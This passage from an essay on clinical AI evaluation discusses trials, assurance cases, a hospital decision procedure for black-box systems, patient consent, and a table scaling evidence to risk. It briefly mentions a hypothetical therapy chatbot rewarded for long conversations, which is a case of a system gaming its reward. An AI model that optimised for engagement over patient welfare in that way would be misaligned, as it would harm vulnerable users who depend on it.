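AI Consult offers a partial test of the proposal. Mateen co-wrote both the proposal and the Penda trial paper. Penda could have made a good plausibility case for the tool, although nobody presented it this way. The tool's instructions reflected national guidelines. Penda had not trained the model, but had repeatedly adjusted the instructions after feedback from clinicians. For oversight, managers tracked unresolved red alerts and investigated adverse events. Expert reviewers later judged most of the advice they sampled sound.

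Yet the trial did not show that patients did better. A clinic relying on a plausibility argument would have been right that AI Consult mostly gave sound advice, but it would not have known whether patients recovered more often. The test is imperfect because the tool advises clinicians instead of talking to patients, and because the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

The proposal by Williams and colleagues has a similar gap in principle. It requires evidence before and after launch that the system conforms to its stated values, but not that patients improve. None of TheraGPT's three claims mentions the comparator, which matters because a chatbot that conforms to its values could help people who would otherwise have no support and harm people who use it in place of a good therapist.

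Williams and colleagues consider all three claims necessary to the argument. If a regulator is 90% confident in each, and the claims are independent, the chance that all three hold is only about 73%.

A plausible argument that a product will help patients is mainly useful for deciding what to test. If the argument is missing or implausible, as it would be for a therapy chatbot rewarded for long conversations, that is a good reason to keep the product away from patients. A convincing argument can justify a first trial and identify what to monitor, but it does not justify claiming that the product works.

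### A decision algorithm for black-box AI

People can't readily follow how a black-box AI system gets from input to output. Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025), in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, argue that this should not disqualify such a system, since doctors use drugs such as paracetamol without fully understanding how they work. They offer hospitals a risk-based decision procedure and apply it to Consent-GPT, a proposed chatbot that would explain an operation to patients in the weeks beforehand and seek their consent.

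1. **Is there a scientific case for it?** The hospital needs a reasonable argument, not proof. Consent-GPT passes, partly because a randomised trial found that language models could deliver clinical information about as well as physicians.
2. **What could go wrong in practice?** Possible problems include biased training data and patients' distrust. The hospital must also check the regulations.
3. **How do the harms and benefits compare?** Patients may understand more and surgeons may save time, but the chatbot could give false information or miss signs that a patient is under pressure. Allen and colleagues judge the risk moderate and the benefits likely to outweigh it.
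4. **What safeguards does that risk require?** A research ethics committee must approve the project. At first, people review every conversation and the surgeon checks every consent. Later, they may review only the difficult ones. A randomised trial or prospective cohort study compares the chatbot with ordinary consent.
5. **Is it affordable, and do patients agree?** Patients can refuse the chatbot and speak to a clinician.

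High-risk systems go through smaller early studies first, while minimal-risk ones can go straight into use with monitoring.

The third step mistakenly gives a benefit more weight when the evidence for it is poor. Allen and colleagues multiply the probability of a harm by its severity and by the uncertainty of the estimates, defined as 1 divided by confidence. Giving more weight to harms with poor evidence is sensibly cautious, but they use the same formula for benefits. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of a benefit worth 10 points and a 25% chance of a harm worth 10. With full confidence in both estimates, the benefit scores 2 and the risk 2.5, so the hospital should reject the system. If confidence in the benefit falls to one half, its score doubles to 4 and the system passes. Multiplying benefits by confidence instead would reduce the score to 1.

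This may do little damage in practice, because Allen and colleagues set no numerical limits and leave the weighing to discussion. Their rule for disagreement matters more. The hospital rejects a system if experts agree that it should not go ahead, but may proceed if they reasonably disagree. Such disagreement resembles equipoise, which justifies a comparison but not routine use. Consent-GPT would get a comparison, but image analysis software would not, because Allen and colleagues place it in the minimal-risk group. Computer-aided mammography could have entered practice by this route, and monitoring without a comparison group might never have revealed how little the software added.

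### The patient's own say

*Artificial Intelligence in Biomedicine* argues that doctors should tell patients about the use of AI, with its expected benefits and risks, before asking them to consent to treatment. Allen and colleagues would offer patients a choice only about systems they deal with directly, and let hospitals introduce administrative ones without asking. This distinction is a poor guide to what matters to patients, because an insurer's forecast of a nursing stay is administrative and the patient never deals with it directly, yet it may affect when their care ends. A better test is whether knowing about the system could change what a reasonable patient would choose, ask or appeal.

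The right to refuse is worth little without a decent alternative. A patient who declines Consent-GPT should see a clinician instead, but could wait longer for surgery if the hospital has cut those appointments to save money. Opting out of a ward-wide alert is harder to arrange, and may be unsafe if nurses have come to depend on the alert.

When benefit depends on values, Allen and colleagues would start from how a reasonable person would rate each outcome, then adjust the ratings after consulting patients and the public. This suits decisions that must be the same for everyone, such as the threshold for triggering an alert on a ward. It works less well when patients can choose differently. One person with advanced cancer may want every chance of a longer life, while another wants to be at home, and an average of their ratings would suit neither of them. In such cases, the system should set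 out the options and their likely results and leave the choice to the patient, especially as language models differ in the values their advice favours.

### How the standard should shift

Zhao writes that the evidence required "should rise with the immediacy and irreversibility of the action". How severe a mistake could be, how good the comparator is and who profits also matter. The table gives one reasonable way to apply these considerations.

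| System | What makes the case easier or harder | Evidence to demand before routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts of discharge summaries | A doctor can correct errors before they reach the patient | Accuracy checks, then regular audits |
| Sepsis alert for nurses | Mistakes can be serious, but the hospital can switch it off | Silent running, then a randomised roll-out that counts deaths |
| Therapy chatbot for people without other care | The comparator is poor, but no clinician sees slow harm | An assurance case, then a trial against what users would otherwise have |
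| Software that adjusts drug doses by itself | Harm can be immediate and permanent | A randomised trial with patient outcomes |
| Forecast used to review insurance cover | The insurer gains if care ends early | Independent review of a random sample of decisions, with follow-up of patients |

The same software can belong in different rows. A chatbot's advice about a sore throat may need only modest evidence if the patient can easily see a doctor the next day. It needs more if the patient would otherwise have seen a doctor that morning, because the chatbot could replace better care. Software is more likely to help when the alternative is poor, but a dangerous error can do just as much harm.

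Profit affects which of a system's mistakes are likely to go uncorrected. An insurer loses money when a forecast keeps patients in a nursing facility too long, so it has a strong reason to find and fix that error. If the forecast sends them home too early, the insurer saves money, and someone else has to look for the mistake. Profit is still not evidence that a system fails, and somebody has to pay for trials. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 registered trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found.
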